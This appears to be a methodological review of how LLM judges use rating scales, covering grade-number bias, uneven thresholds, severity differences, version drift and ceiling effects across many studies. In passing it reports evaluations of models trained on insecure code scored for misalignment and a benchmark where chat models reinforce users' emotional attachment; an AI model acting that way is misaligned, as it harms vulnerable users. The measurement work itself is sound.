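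The range mattered more where the judge had more discretion. Kim and colleagues compared four benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, with four they call judgment-intensive. On average, 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points on the checkable benchmarks and 19.9% on the judgment-intensive ones. However, IFEval, the most sensitive benchmark at 26.0%, tests explicit constraints and might belong in the checkable group. Moving it there narrows the gap to 14.6% versus 17.9%. Alignment papers mostly use judges for qualities that have no checkable answer, so the higher figure is more relevant to them.

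Scores on the odd ranges were distorted because the judge kept using familiar numbers. On 0–5 it gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On 6.2–7.2 it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of them, which converts to (7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2), or 80 points out of 100. An answer that would have earned full marks on an ordinary scale therefore loses 20 points. On 1.3–2.04, where the familiar number 2.0 is just below the maximum, scores stayed much closer to those on an ordinary scale. Telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores on 6.2–7.2 that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. The instruction also defines only the top score, so the spacing of the lower grades remains undefined.

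How much scores change with the scale depends on the judge. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 88.0% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Yet Gemma-3-4B was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On two benchmarks with known solutions, it scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 87% of the time, counting ties as half. Checking only how this judge ranks answers would therefore not have revealed how unstable its scores were.

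### Renumbering the grades

A rubric usually attaches a description to each number, such as "5 = excellent", which should give the number a fixed meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by reversing the numbers and keeping the descriptions, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. It then converted each reversed score s back to the original scale as 6 − s. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same grade either way.

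Judges also change their grades when the prompt stays the same, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal version twice. They took the agreement between the two normal runs and subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed versions. The table shows the results for five of their seven judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings.

| Judge | Same grade on a repeat run | Same grade after reversal | Difference (points) |
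|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 76% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Across five benchmarks, the difference was positive in 34 of 35 cases and exceeded 2 percentage points in 30. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Roe and colleagues used, had the worst result on SummEval.

A judge could misread a scale on which 1 is best, because such scales are unusual, and still use an ordinary scale well. A further check on GPT-4o-mini provides evidence against simple confusion. On a subset of SummEval, it agreed with itself 90% of the time on the normal scale and 87% on the reversed one, but only 65% across the two. Its grades on the reversed scale were therefore different but almost as consistent, though it may still have misread that scale in a systematic way.

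These rates measure how often a grade changed, not the distance between grades. But they make it less likely that better descriptions alone would make the scale even. Even if a developer wrote five descriptions that marked exactly equal steps in quality, the judge might still depart from them because it favours certain numerals. Discretion seems to matter here too, since six of the seven judges had their smallest difference on factual consistency, which they could check against the source text, and their largest on coherence or relevance.

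Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer in both directions and averaging the two. This raised agreement with human ratings of individual answers in 13 of 14 cases, but the rank correlation never rose by more than 0.04. Averaging is only a partial remedy because it doesn't guarantee equal steps between scores. If a judge overuses the number 4 in both directions, the average mixes an excess of 4s with an excess of 2s.

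### Three ordinary scales against human raters

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used only the common 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rated the same 150 items on all three scales, and could use fractions. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical numbers. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater scores consistently higher or uses a narrower range of scores.

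The average human score and the average LLM score agreed best on 0–5 (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). The differences are modest, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for the conversations in MT-Bench and 0–100 for STS-B, where raters judge how similar two sentences are. These results are a better reason to test a scale on the task at hand than to use 0–5 everywhere. They also can't show that 0–5 is evenly spaced, since the students may have used the numbers unevenly themselves.

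On a larger set of 5,497 items, Li and colleagues converted each LLM's scores on the three scales to the same units and compared them. The average intraclass correlation was 0.96 on MoralChoice (moral dilemmas) and 0.95 on ToxiGen (toxic language), but 0.74 on MT-Bench. The LLMs sampled their scores at random from their output probabilities, so repeating the same scale would also have produced some disagreement. Still, converting a gap on a 0–10 scale to compare it with one on a 0–100 scale is more reliable for toxicity than for the general quality of a conversation.

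### Thresholds between adjacent grades

Changing the scale shows that the numbers are unstable, but a researcher needs the thresholds between grades to find which steps are too wide or too narrow. A threshold is the level of latent quality (the unobserved quantity behind the scores) at which the judge is equally likely to give either of two adjacent grades. As quality rises past the threshold between 3 and 4, a 4 becomes more likely than a 3. A five-point scale has four thresholds, and if they are evenly spaced, the three middle grades each cover an equal range of quality.

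Thresholds can even be out of order. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 2 with 40% probability, a 3 with 20% and a 4 with 40%. Since a 2 is more likely than a 3, the answer lies below the threshold between 2 and 3. But a 4 is also more likely than a 3, so the answer lies above the threshold between 3 and 4. That threshold must therefore be lower than the one between 2 and 3. A 3 is then never the most likely grade, whatever the answer's quality. Higher grades still go with better answers on average, but a small improvement often moves an answer's grade straight from 2 to 4.

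In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) estimated thresholds for nine LLMs with a Rasch model, a standard statistical model for ratings. The LLMs rated 5,990 social media comments on ten questions from an existing hate speech survey, nearly all with five response options. The thresholds were in order for the questions about sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. For insult and status, one step each was out of order. For dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds followed no general order.

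The LLMs nevertheless agreed with one another on most questions. On violence, their agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges can agree while using a scale unevenly, because several can skip the same middle option. A developer who replaced one judge with another and got similar scores would learn that the two use the scale similarly, but both may use it unevenly.

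Human raters had similar trouble with the survey. Researchers had to merge response options on eight of the ten questions to make the human ratings fit the Rasch model better, and they reduced the question on genocide to two options. So the disorder may come partly from the questions. For example, the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" seems unclear when the question is whether a comment calls for genocide.

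Sachdeva and Boudol then used the merged options to compare a scale built from the LLMs' ratings with one built from people's. The two scales ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916. Sachdeva and Boudol also compared how hateful a comment had to be before raters would endorse each question. The milder questions on respect, attack and insult had similar relative spacing on both scales, but those on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale. It may therefore be fairly safe to compare distances between mild comments, but the same distance near the severe end could mean different things to an LLM and a person.

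The LLMs in this experiment rated people's comments for hatefulness, which is a different task from rating the helpfulness of a model's answers. The method is more likely to transfer to that task than the numbers are. A developer could estimate a judge's thresholds from its scores on the developer's own prompts, then check whether they are spaced unevenly enough to overturn a reported gap. The result would still depend on the statistical model, because that model defines the unit for measuring the thresholds.

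### Favourite numbers and avoided extremes

Judges also return some numbers far more often than others. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is caused by alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. The study compares four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters before and after this training. The models graded translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9.

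After alignment, the scores clustered around 8 for many language pairs, even where the human scores were distributed quite differently. One measure of this clustering is kurtosis, which is high when most values sit close together and a few lie far away. On the version used here, a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. For English–German translations, the kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 to 128. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar correction but in only 15 of 28 on translation, where Gemma's rose for every language pair and Qwen's for just one. Kurtosis can also miss clustering, because a judge that gives half the answers a 1 and the other half an 8 has very low kurtosis.

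Yet the aligned models were usually the better judges. Their scores correlated more closely with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, probably because the unaligned models followed the grading instructions poorly and gave scores that were partly random. Clustered scores can still rank models correctly, but clustering affects the size of the gaps between them. If a judge gives an 8 to everything from a serviceable translation to a very good one, an intervention that improves translations within that range won't raise their scores, while one that moves them from just below the range to just inside it will raise their scores by a point or more.

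Other judges avoid the ends of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had LLMs from three companies grade 597 clock drawings from a test of cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the sample contained almost equal numbers of drawings at each grade. The LLMs tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0 and a 4 to those that deserved a 5. Some of this is unavoidable, because a drawing that deserves a 0 can only be misgraded upwards. But random errors would also turn some 1s into 0s, and the LLMs gave too few 0s and 5s overall. Showing GPT-5 thirty graded examples, five for each grade, didn't remove the effect.

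Compressing only the ends of the scale changes the ratios between gaps, whereas compressing the whole scale evenly would preserve them. A drawing that improves from a true 4 to a true 5 may gain nothing, while one that improves from 2 to 3 gains a full point. GPT-5's grades were still within one point of the reference for 92% of the drawings, so a researcher who checked only approximate agreement could easily miss the problem.

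GPT-5-mini, by contrast, gave the top score to nearly four in five answers. But the tasks were very different, since GPT-5-mini was grading its own answers and the other judge was grading drawings by elderly patients. A developer therefore can't assume that LLM judges generally cluster their scores at the top or in the middle and correct for that, and has to check the distribution of scores for the particular judge and task.

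### Do probability-weighted scores solve the problem?

Averaging over the judge's probabilities recovers some of the information lost when scores cluster, as the ties in Wang and colleagues' experiment showed. But averaging treats the scores as equally spaced, so it can't be used to detect or correct uneven steps between them.

Weighting each grade by the probability the judge assigns it gives finer scores, but it doesn't make uneven steps between grades equal. Suppose the grades 6, 7 and 8 stand for 10, 20 and 50 units of quality. An answer for which the judge is evenly split between 6 and 7 scores 6.5 and is worth 15 units on average. An answer split evenly between 7 and 8 scores 7.5 and is worth 35. Moving from 6.5 to 7 therefore adds 5 units, while moving from 7 to 7.5 adds 15, three times as much.

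Real judges may do better than this example, because their probabilities could change with quality in a way that partly smooths the steps. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open models rate political texts from 1 to 9 on qualities such as how negative a campaign advertisement was. They compared the ratings with a reference scale built from people's pairwise comparisons. Weighting usually brought both the order of the texts and the distances between them closer to the reference scale, so it does more than break ties. The evidence on distances is only as reliable as the reference scale, whose spacing also depends on a statistical model.

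Weighting scores by their probabilities did little when the judge was very confident. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, with nearly all the probability on that one number, so the weighted average hardly differed from the most likely score and the results stayed bunched around a few values. Smoother scores also aren't necessarily more accurate. Sato and colleagues reweighted the scores their judges had sampled to bring the overall distribution closer to the human one. On English–German translation, this reduced the clustering for all four models, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly for two and fell for the other two.

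Even weighted scores can put the advertisements in nearly the right order while getting the distances between them wrong. Without any worked examples in the prompt, the scores from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 with the reference scale. But Llama's typical error in placing an advertisement on that scale was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Licht and colleagues conclude that either model is adequate for a researcher who needs only the order of the texts, but one who needs the distances might prefer Qwen.

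## Does the size of a gap hold when the judge changes or a person does the rating?

Licht and colleagues found that two models could rank campaign advertisements almost equally well but differ in how accurately they placed them on a scale. A researcher who reports a score gap from one judge therefore needs to know how that judge's scores relate to those that another judge, or a person, would give the same answers.

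### Shift, stretch and curve

Suppose a judge gives a 4 to every answer from an untreated model, a 6 to every answer from a model treated with method A, and a 5 to every answer from a model treated with method B. Method A's gap over the untreated model is 2 points, and method B's is 1. The table compares this judge with three possible replacements that rank the models in the same order.

| Judge | Untreated | Method A | Method B | Gap for A | Gap for B | A's gap divided by B's |
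|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement that differs by a shift | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement that differs by a stretch | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Replacement that differs by a curve | 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

A shift adds the same amount to every score, so the gaps stay the same. A stretch multiplies every gap by the same factor, so the gaps change, but method A's is still twice method B's. Shifts and stretches are the only relabellings that an interval scale permits. Any other relation that keeps the order is a curve, and under a curve only the order of individual scores is guaranteed to stay the same. The order of two averages can change, as in the earlier example, where relabelling a single grade reversed an effect.

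Judges can also disagree about which of two answers is better. In that case no relabelling of one judge's scores will produce the other's.

Researchers usually validate a judge with a rank correlation, which can't distinguish these cases. It replaces each score with its rank and discards the distances between scores, so it equals 1 for every replacement in the table. An ordinary correlation coefficient is only slightly more informative. It subtracts each judge's average and divides by each judge's spread, which removes any shift or stretch. A curved relationship between the two judges' scores lowers it, but often not by much. If one judge scores ten answers from 1 to 10 and another gives the squares of those numbers, the correlation is 0.97. Yet the gap between the second judge's top two scores, 81 and 100, is more than six times the gap between its bottom two, 1 and 4.

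### Severity in essay grading

The clearest evidence of shifts comes from essay grading. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on the exam's scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

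On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human graders, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same essays 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points. ENEM awards marks for five skills in steps of 40, so this is equivalent to more than one step on every skill. But all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from online essay-correction services and may be unreliable, but that doesn't affect the difference between the two judges, because both are compared with the same human average.

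Trained people differed far less than LLM judges in how harshly they scored. Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that two trained raters had each scored. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while those of 11 LLM judges spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges tend to cover a wider range than two people, but the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the difference in group size.

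A judge's severity doesn't change the gap between two models' average scores if the same judge scores both and is equally severe with each. It does matter if the researcher counts answers above a cut-off instead. With a pass mark of 600, for example, 56% of all the ENEM essays passed by the human score but failed by the score of Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the more severe judges. Studies that report the percentage of answers below some alignment score have the same problem.

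The judges also disagreed in ways that a shift can't explain. Differences in severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variance in ENEM scores (a standard deviation of 64 points). Another 14.3% (59 points) came from judges differing over particular essays, beyond severity and random variation between runs. Disagreements specific to single essays will largely cancel in an average, but the 14.3% also includes any stretch or curve in a judge's scale, which won't cancel.

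One likely distortion is compression, in which a judge scores weak work too high and strong work too low. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, so their gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller than the human one. Much of this apparent compression could come from errors in the human scores, though. Some essays land in the bottom fifth because a human marker was harsh, and a perfectly accurate judge would score those essays higher.

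To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. In this exploratory check, all 11 judges showed compression on two of the four essay sets. There was no compression on the third, and on the fourth the judges typically exaggerated the difference between weak and strong essays. A correction factor estimated on one kind of essay could therefore make the gaps on another kind less accurate. The check also doesn't show whether the compression is even across the scale or varies along it.

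### Effects that change sign

*CoMPASS* is the more worrying case for measuring the effect of an intervention, because two judges ranked the models almost identically but disagreed on the sign of 7 of 24 effects. In each of its 800 conversations, an LLM plays a user talking to one of eight chat models. In most conditions the user puts pressure on the model by growing steadily more attached to it, more dependent on it or more convinced that it has a mind, while in the control condition the user does none of this. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour, where 0 means that the model maintains a boundary, 1 that it is neutral, and 3 that it actively reinforces the attachment. An effect is the average score under pressure minus the average in the control condition.

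With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 22 of the 24 effects were statistically significant increases, compared with only 12 with GPT-5.2. Claude gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while GPT-5.2 gave that score to only 9%. The control conversations averaged 0.29 under Claude and 1.21 under GPT-5.2, so pressure had much less room to raise GPT-5.2's scores. *CoMPASS* suggests that a clause in the rubric caused the difference. Under this clause, judges should give a 1 for ordinary empathy towards a distressed user, and GPT-5.2 may have applied it to every kind of behaviour.

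Five of the seven reversals involve the two Claude models tested, which had the lowest scores. For the other six models, 16 of 18 effects kept their sign. A shift between the judges' scores can't reverse a sign, and a curve may not explain the reversals either. An ordinary reply to a homework question is arguably neutral and so deserves a 1, while an explicit refusal to be the user's closest friend deserves a 0. If a judge scores replies this way, pressure will lower the score of any model that responds by setting boundaries, which won't happen if the judge gives both replies a 0. No relabelling could reconcile two such judges, because they would disagree about which replies belong at the bottom of the scale. Nobody has yet compared either judge with human ratings on this benchmark, so it is unclear which one is right.

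Differences between models were more stable. *CoMPASS* reports that the highest-scoring model scored 7.1 times as high as the lowest under Claude but only 2.4 times as high under GPT-5.2, and concludes that the amount of separation depends on the judge. However, adding the same amount to every score would change that ratio without changing the distances between models. Those distances are more informative, and we can estimate them from the average difference between the two judges' scores for each model. If GPT-5.2 gave higher scores in nearly every conversation, adding that difference to Claude's average gives GPT-5.2's average. These estimates reproduce the ratio of 2.4 and the rank correlation of 0.98, so they are probably close. The table gives four of the eight models.

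| Model tested | Average score from Claude Sonnet 4 | Estimated average score from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.99 | 1.66 |

The gap between the lowest and highest models is similar under both judges, at 0.85 points under Claude and about 0.96 under GPT-5.2. The gaps within that range differ more. The gap between Claude Haiku and GPT-5-nano nearly doubles, from 0.25 under Claude to 0.46 under GPT-5.2, while the gap between Gemini and Grok falls by almost half, from 0.19 to 0.10, so the relationship between the two judges' scores is not linear. A researcher could safely say that Grok and Claude Haiku are far apart, but not that one improvement is twice as large as another.

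The same data show that a high overall rank correlation can overstate how well two judges agree, even on order. The rank correlation between the judges' overall scores was 0.80 across all 800 conversations, but it averaged 0.47 within a single tested model and was below 0.2 for some models. The overall correlation is high largely because the models differ so much from one another. Testing an intervention means comparing scores within one model, where most of that variation is missing, so the within-model correlation is the relevant one.

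### Gaps that differ by a factor

The best direct comparison of a judge's gaps with a person's is still the small one in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. The judge and the human rated 20 pairs on overall usefulness and three narrower criteria, all on a scale from 1 to 5. For overall usefulness, the judge's gap was 2.8 times the human's.

| Criterion | Human's gap | Judge's gap | Judge's gap divided by human's | Rank correlation |
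|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of comments | 3.45 | 3.85 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Clarity of names | 2.55 | 3.55 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| Clarity of structure | 0.60 | 1.35 | 2.3 | 0.37 |
| Overall usefulness | 1.25 | 3.45 | 2.8 | 0.77 |

No single factor would convert the judge's gaps into the human's, because the judge's gaps in the table are between 1.1 and 2.8 times as large, depending on the criterion. A higher rank correlation didn't guarantee a closer match in gap size. Overall usefulness had a much higher correlation than structure but also a larger factor. The gaps were closest on comments, where both raters found almost nothing useful in the untidied code and so had little to disagree about.

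Most of the disagreement about overall usefulness was over the untidied code, which the human rated 3.00 on average and the judge rated 1.30. For the tidied code, the averages were 4.25 and 4.75. The human had no experience of reverse engineering, and a specialist might have rated the untidied code differently. When shown four pairs twice, the human repeated the same rating only a quarter of the time. That inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain why the judge's gaps were larger, since they were larger on 17 of the 20 pairs. Self-preference might be part of the explanation, because the same developer made the judge and the model that tidied the code.

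Two LLM judges can produce gaps that differ by a similar factor. To check their judge, Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini score the same 100 completions from 0 to 10. Of these, 51 came from models trained on insecure code and 49 from models trained on secure code. The two groups' average scores differed by 1.04 points under Claude and 0.54 under GPT-4.1-mini.

This ratio of nearly two to one is weak evidence about emergent misalignment, because the sample balanced low, middling and high scores and included models that didn't show the effect. Completions from the insecure-code models scored as more aligned on average, the opposite of the main result. The two judges' scores also differed by an average of 2.27 points per completion, and each group had only about 50 completions, so chance could easily produce a half-point difference between the gaps.

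The score distributions are more informative. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the completions, and Claude did so for 39%. A judge that scores most answers at the ends of the scale will exaggerate improvements across the middle and miss improvements among answers that are already good. Claude's scores for 94% of the completions were identical across three repeated runs, which shows that Claude would report nearly the same gap again, but not that another judge would.

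Schreiber and Goldstein argue that their comparisons between insecure and secure models are robust because the two judges order the completions similarly. The rank correlation of 0.60 supports this only moderately. We would need a second judge's scores for each model separately to tell whether DeepSeek-V3.1's gap is really three times Qwen3-235B's.

### Where the choice of judge matters less

Some conclusions survive a change of judge. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) studied ways of compressing language models for financial work. Many compression methods run sample text through the model to decide how to simplify it, and the study tested whether financial examples work better for this than generic text. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether each answer was correct on three sets of financial questions.

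Ye and colleagues then rescored every compressed model with Claude Sonnet 5. Accuracy rose by 4 to 15 percentage points because Claude accepted more borderline answers, but all the significant differences between sample texts remained significant and kept their direction. This is a stronger check than a correlation between judges because it repeats the comparisons that support the conclusions.

The check covers only the direction of the effects, and their sizes may well have changed. If Claude raised one model's accuracy by 4 points and another's by 15, the gap between them would change by 11 points. For comparison, the financial examples recovered 8 to 9 points of average accuracy on numerical tasks for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after pruning, which compresses a model by removing some of its weights.

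The kind of verdict probably helped keep the gaps similar. The judges compared each answer with a known solution, which ratings of helpfulness don't have, and marked it correct or incorrect. Each percentage point is therefore one more accepted answer in a hundred, so the steps on the scale are equal, though some judges can still be stricter than others. DeepSeek and Claude agreed on 91.6% of a sample of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers labelled the cases on which they disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and matched DeepSeek about three times in five.

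Graded scores can also come close to human ones. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested 120 judges, which combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail. Each judge rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521 others, and 10 to 15 people rated each sentence for comparison. With all ratings converted to a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by an average of only 0.11 points across the two tasks, and by more than 0.3 points in 7% of cases.

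A small difference between averages doesn't rule out compression, since scores that are too high at the bottom can cancel scores that are too low at the top. The errors on individual sentences are better evidence. For sentiment they averaged 0.37 points, which makes severe compression unlikely on a scale six points wide. Errors were larger for toxicity, where 83% of the judges had an average error above half a point. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Using the same scale for both models would avoid most of that problem, to the extent that changing the scale moves all scores by the same amount.

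This is good evidence that LLMs can reproduce the distances between human ratings of a simple property when the texts range from one extreme to the other. It applies less directly to interventions such as fine-tuning, which may improve helpfulness by a few tenths of a point. An error that is small relative to the whole scale can be as large as that improvement. The study also compared scores for sentences, not gaps between models.

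### New versions of the same judge

A researcher can change judges without intending to, because developers regularly update and withdraw models. Sunkavalli measured the effect by having successive model versions score the same 977 ENEM essays.

| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
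| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A researcher couldn't extrapolate from them, since two successive updates of Claude Sonnet moved the scores in opposite directions. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one hosting service, so some of the differences may come from how the service runs them.

The risk is greatest when different judge versions score the two sides of a comparison. Suppose a developer grades a model with Sonnet 4.5, trains it further and grades it again with Sonnet 4.6. The model's score would fall by 133 points on this scale even if its answers had not changed. That drop is about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores, which is enough to hide a substantial improvement.

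Scoring both sides with the same judge version removes the shift, but two studies that do this with different versions may still report different gaps. The change in score between two versions varied from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. Random variation between runs would produce a standard deviation of about 35 on average, so at least the larger values show that the update did more than add a constant to every score.

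The older version may also become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Researchers who keep the models' original answers can at least grade both sets again with a current judge. They can also keep a fixed set of texts and score it with each new version. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect each of the four larger changes with at least 86% probability, but the 19-point change required about 100. This test compares average scores, so it would detect a shift but could miss a stretch in the gaps between scores. To find a stretch, researchers would need stored answers from two models with a clear gap under the old version, so they could check whether the gap is the same size under the new one.

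## What happens to score gaps near the top of the scale?

Even a judge that never changed and spaced its grades perfectly evenly would have a highest grade. An answer that already has a 10 can't score 11, however much an intervention improves it. If many answers sit at the maximum, real differences between them disappear from the average. This is the ceiling effect. (A scale has a floor too, as in *CoMPASS*, where models that already scored near 0 in the control condition could hardly score lower under pressure.)

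### A model of a capped score

Suppose the latent quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1.5, in the same units as the judge's points. The judge reports this quality exactly up to 10 and gives a 10 to everything above. A latent quality of 12 doesn't mean "better than perfect" here, only better than the judge requires for full marks. The average score is then

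average score = μ × Φ(z) − 1.5 × φ(z) + 10 × (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (10 − μ) / 1.5

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, which here is the share of answers below the cap. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z. The first two terms give the contribution to the average from answers below the cap, and the last term gives the contribution from the rest, which all score 10. With a latent mean of 8, z is 1.33 and 91% of the answers lie below the cap, so the average score is 7.270 − 0.246 + 0.912 = 7.936.

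| Latent mean | Answers at the cap | Average score | Gap from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9% | 7.94 | |
| 9 | 25% | 8.77 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 50% | 9.40 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 75% | 9.77 | 0.37 |

Latent quality rises by one point from each row to the next, but the score gap shrinks from 0.84 to 0.37. A one-point improvement therefore raises the score less than half as much for a model that starts at a latent quality of 10 as for one that starts at 8.

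When every answer improves slightly, the average score rises in proportion to the share of answers below the cap, because answers at the cap can't score any higher. A judge that rounds to whole numbers also gives a 10 to answers just short of the cap, so its share of 10s somewhat overstates the loss. The loss begins before the average looks suspiciously high. When the answers of a model that averages 7.94 improve by one point, its average score rises by only five-sixths of a point.

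A cap also distorts comparisons between two methods applied to the same model. If the model starts at 9, a method that adds one latent point produces a score gap of 0.63, and a method that adds two produces a score gap of 1.00. The second method adds twice as much but appears to add only 1.6 times as much.

### How often judges give high scores

Preference datasets show how small score gaps can be near the top of the scale, because each prompt comes with two answers that should differ in quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges separately score the chosen and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts from one such dataset, the Tülu Preference Mixture. On a scale from 1 to 10, the chosen answers often averaged above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly less. Two of the strongest judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1,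 gave even the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. Replacing every rejected answer with the chosen one would therefore raise the average score only slightly.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges gave both answers the same score for 53% of the pairs on average. They scored the chosen answer higher for 34% and the rejected answer higher for 13%. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so people might also consider some of the tied pairs equally good.

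Scores can cluster heavily at the top of the scale even when a study uses several judges. *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes fictional chat conversations about the abuse of women and girls, as data for research on detecting abuse. Four LLM judges rated its conversations and those of eight comparison systems on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. Of the 171,155 ratings, 57.5% were exactly 5 and 89.3% were 4 or 5. For ConVAWG's own conversations, the figures were 75.1% and 98.3%.

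Some judges' scores clustered near the top of the scale more than others'. The table gives the judges' average ratings of how human the conversations from three of the systems seemed. SynDG is another framework for generating dialogues, and the middle column covers conversations that GPT-5.2 wrote from a single prompt.

| Judge | SynDG | GPT-5.2 from one prompt | ConVAWG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.28 | 4.75 | 4.78 |
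| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 2.88 | 4.88 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.49 | 3.71 | 4.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.78 | 4.04 | 4.02 |

DeepSeek scored all nine systems between 4.28 and 4.78, while Qwen's scores ranged from 2.49 to 4.27. Gemini's scores had the widest spread, but it rated the GPT-5.2 conversations 4.88 out of 5. ConVAWG could therefore lead by at most 0.12 points under Gemini, compared with the 0.56-point lead it had under Qwen. A judge's overall spread doesn't show whether it can separate the best models. A small gap doesn't always indicate a ceiling either, because the GPT-5.2 judge rated the same two systems almost equally when both were nearly a full point below the maximum.

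### Good answers, lenient judges and easy prompts

A high average may mean that the answers really are close to the best possible, that the judge is lenient, or that the prompts are so easy that even weak models answer them well. A statistical model described in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), the many-facet Rasch model, makes the difficulty of separating these causes precise. For each grade k, it sets

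log-odds of grade k rather than k − 1 = ability − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

where ability belongs to the model under test, difficulty to the prompt, severity to the judge, and the threshold to the grade. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If several judges score several models on the same prompts, the researcher can estimate which judge is more lenient and which prompts are easier than others. But adding one to every model's ability and one to every prompt's difficulty leaves all the predicted grades unchanged. The scores alone can't show whether all the models are good or all the prompts easy. For that, a researcher needs new prompts or answers whose quality is known independently.

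| Test | If the answers are near the best possible | If the judge is lenient | If the prompts are too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the judge flawed answers to the same prompts | low scores | high scores | low scores |
| Give the models harder prompts | scores stay high | scores stay high | scores fall and the models separate |

The flaws have to be realistic, such as a wrong step in an otherwise fluent solution, because even a lenient judge will mark down gibberish.

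*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) came close to running the first test. Four open models graded reference answers in 27 languages, most of them written by people, on a scale from 1 to 5. The references averaged above 4.5 on both question answering and translation, as good answers should. When the same judges graded the outputs of real systems, the scores spread more widely. The language of the text accounted for 32.5% of the variance in translation scores when the data included real system translations, but only 3.0% without them.

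So these judges did give lower scores when quality varied, and their high scores for the references were due at least partly to the references themselves. The comparison doesn't rule out leniency, because the system outputs may have deserved even lower scores.

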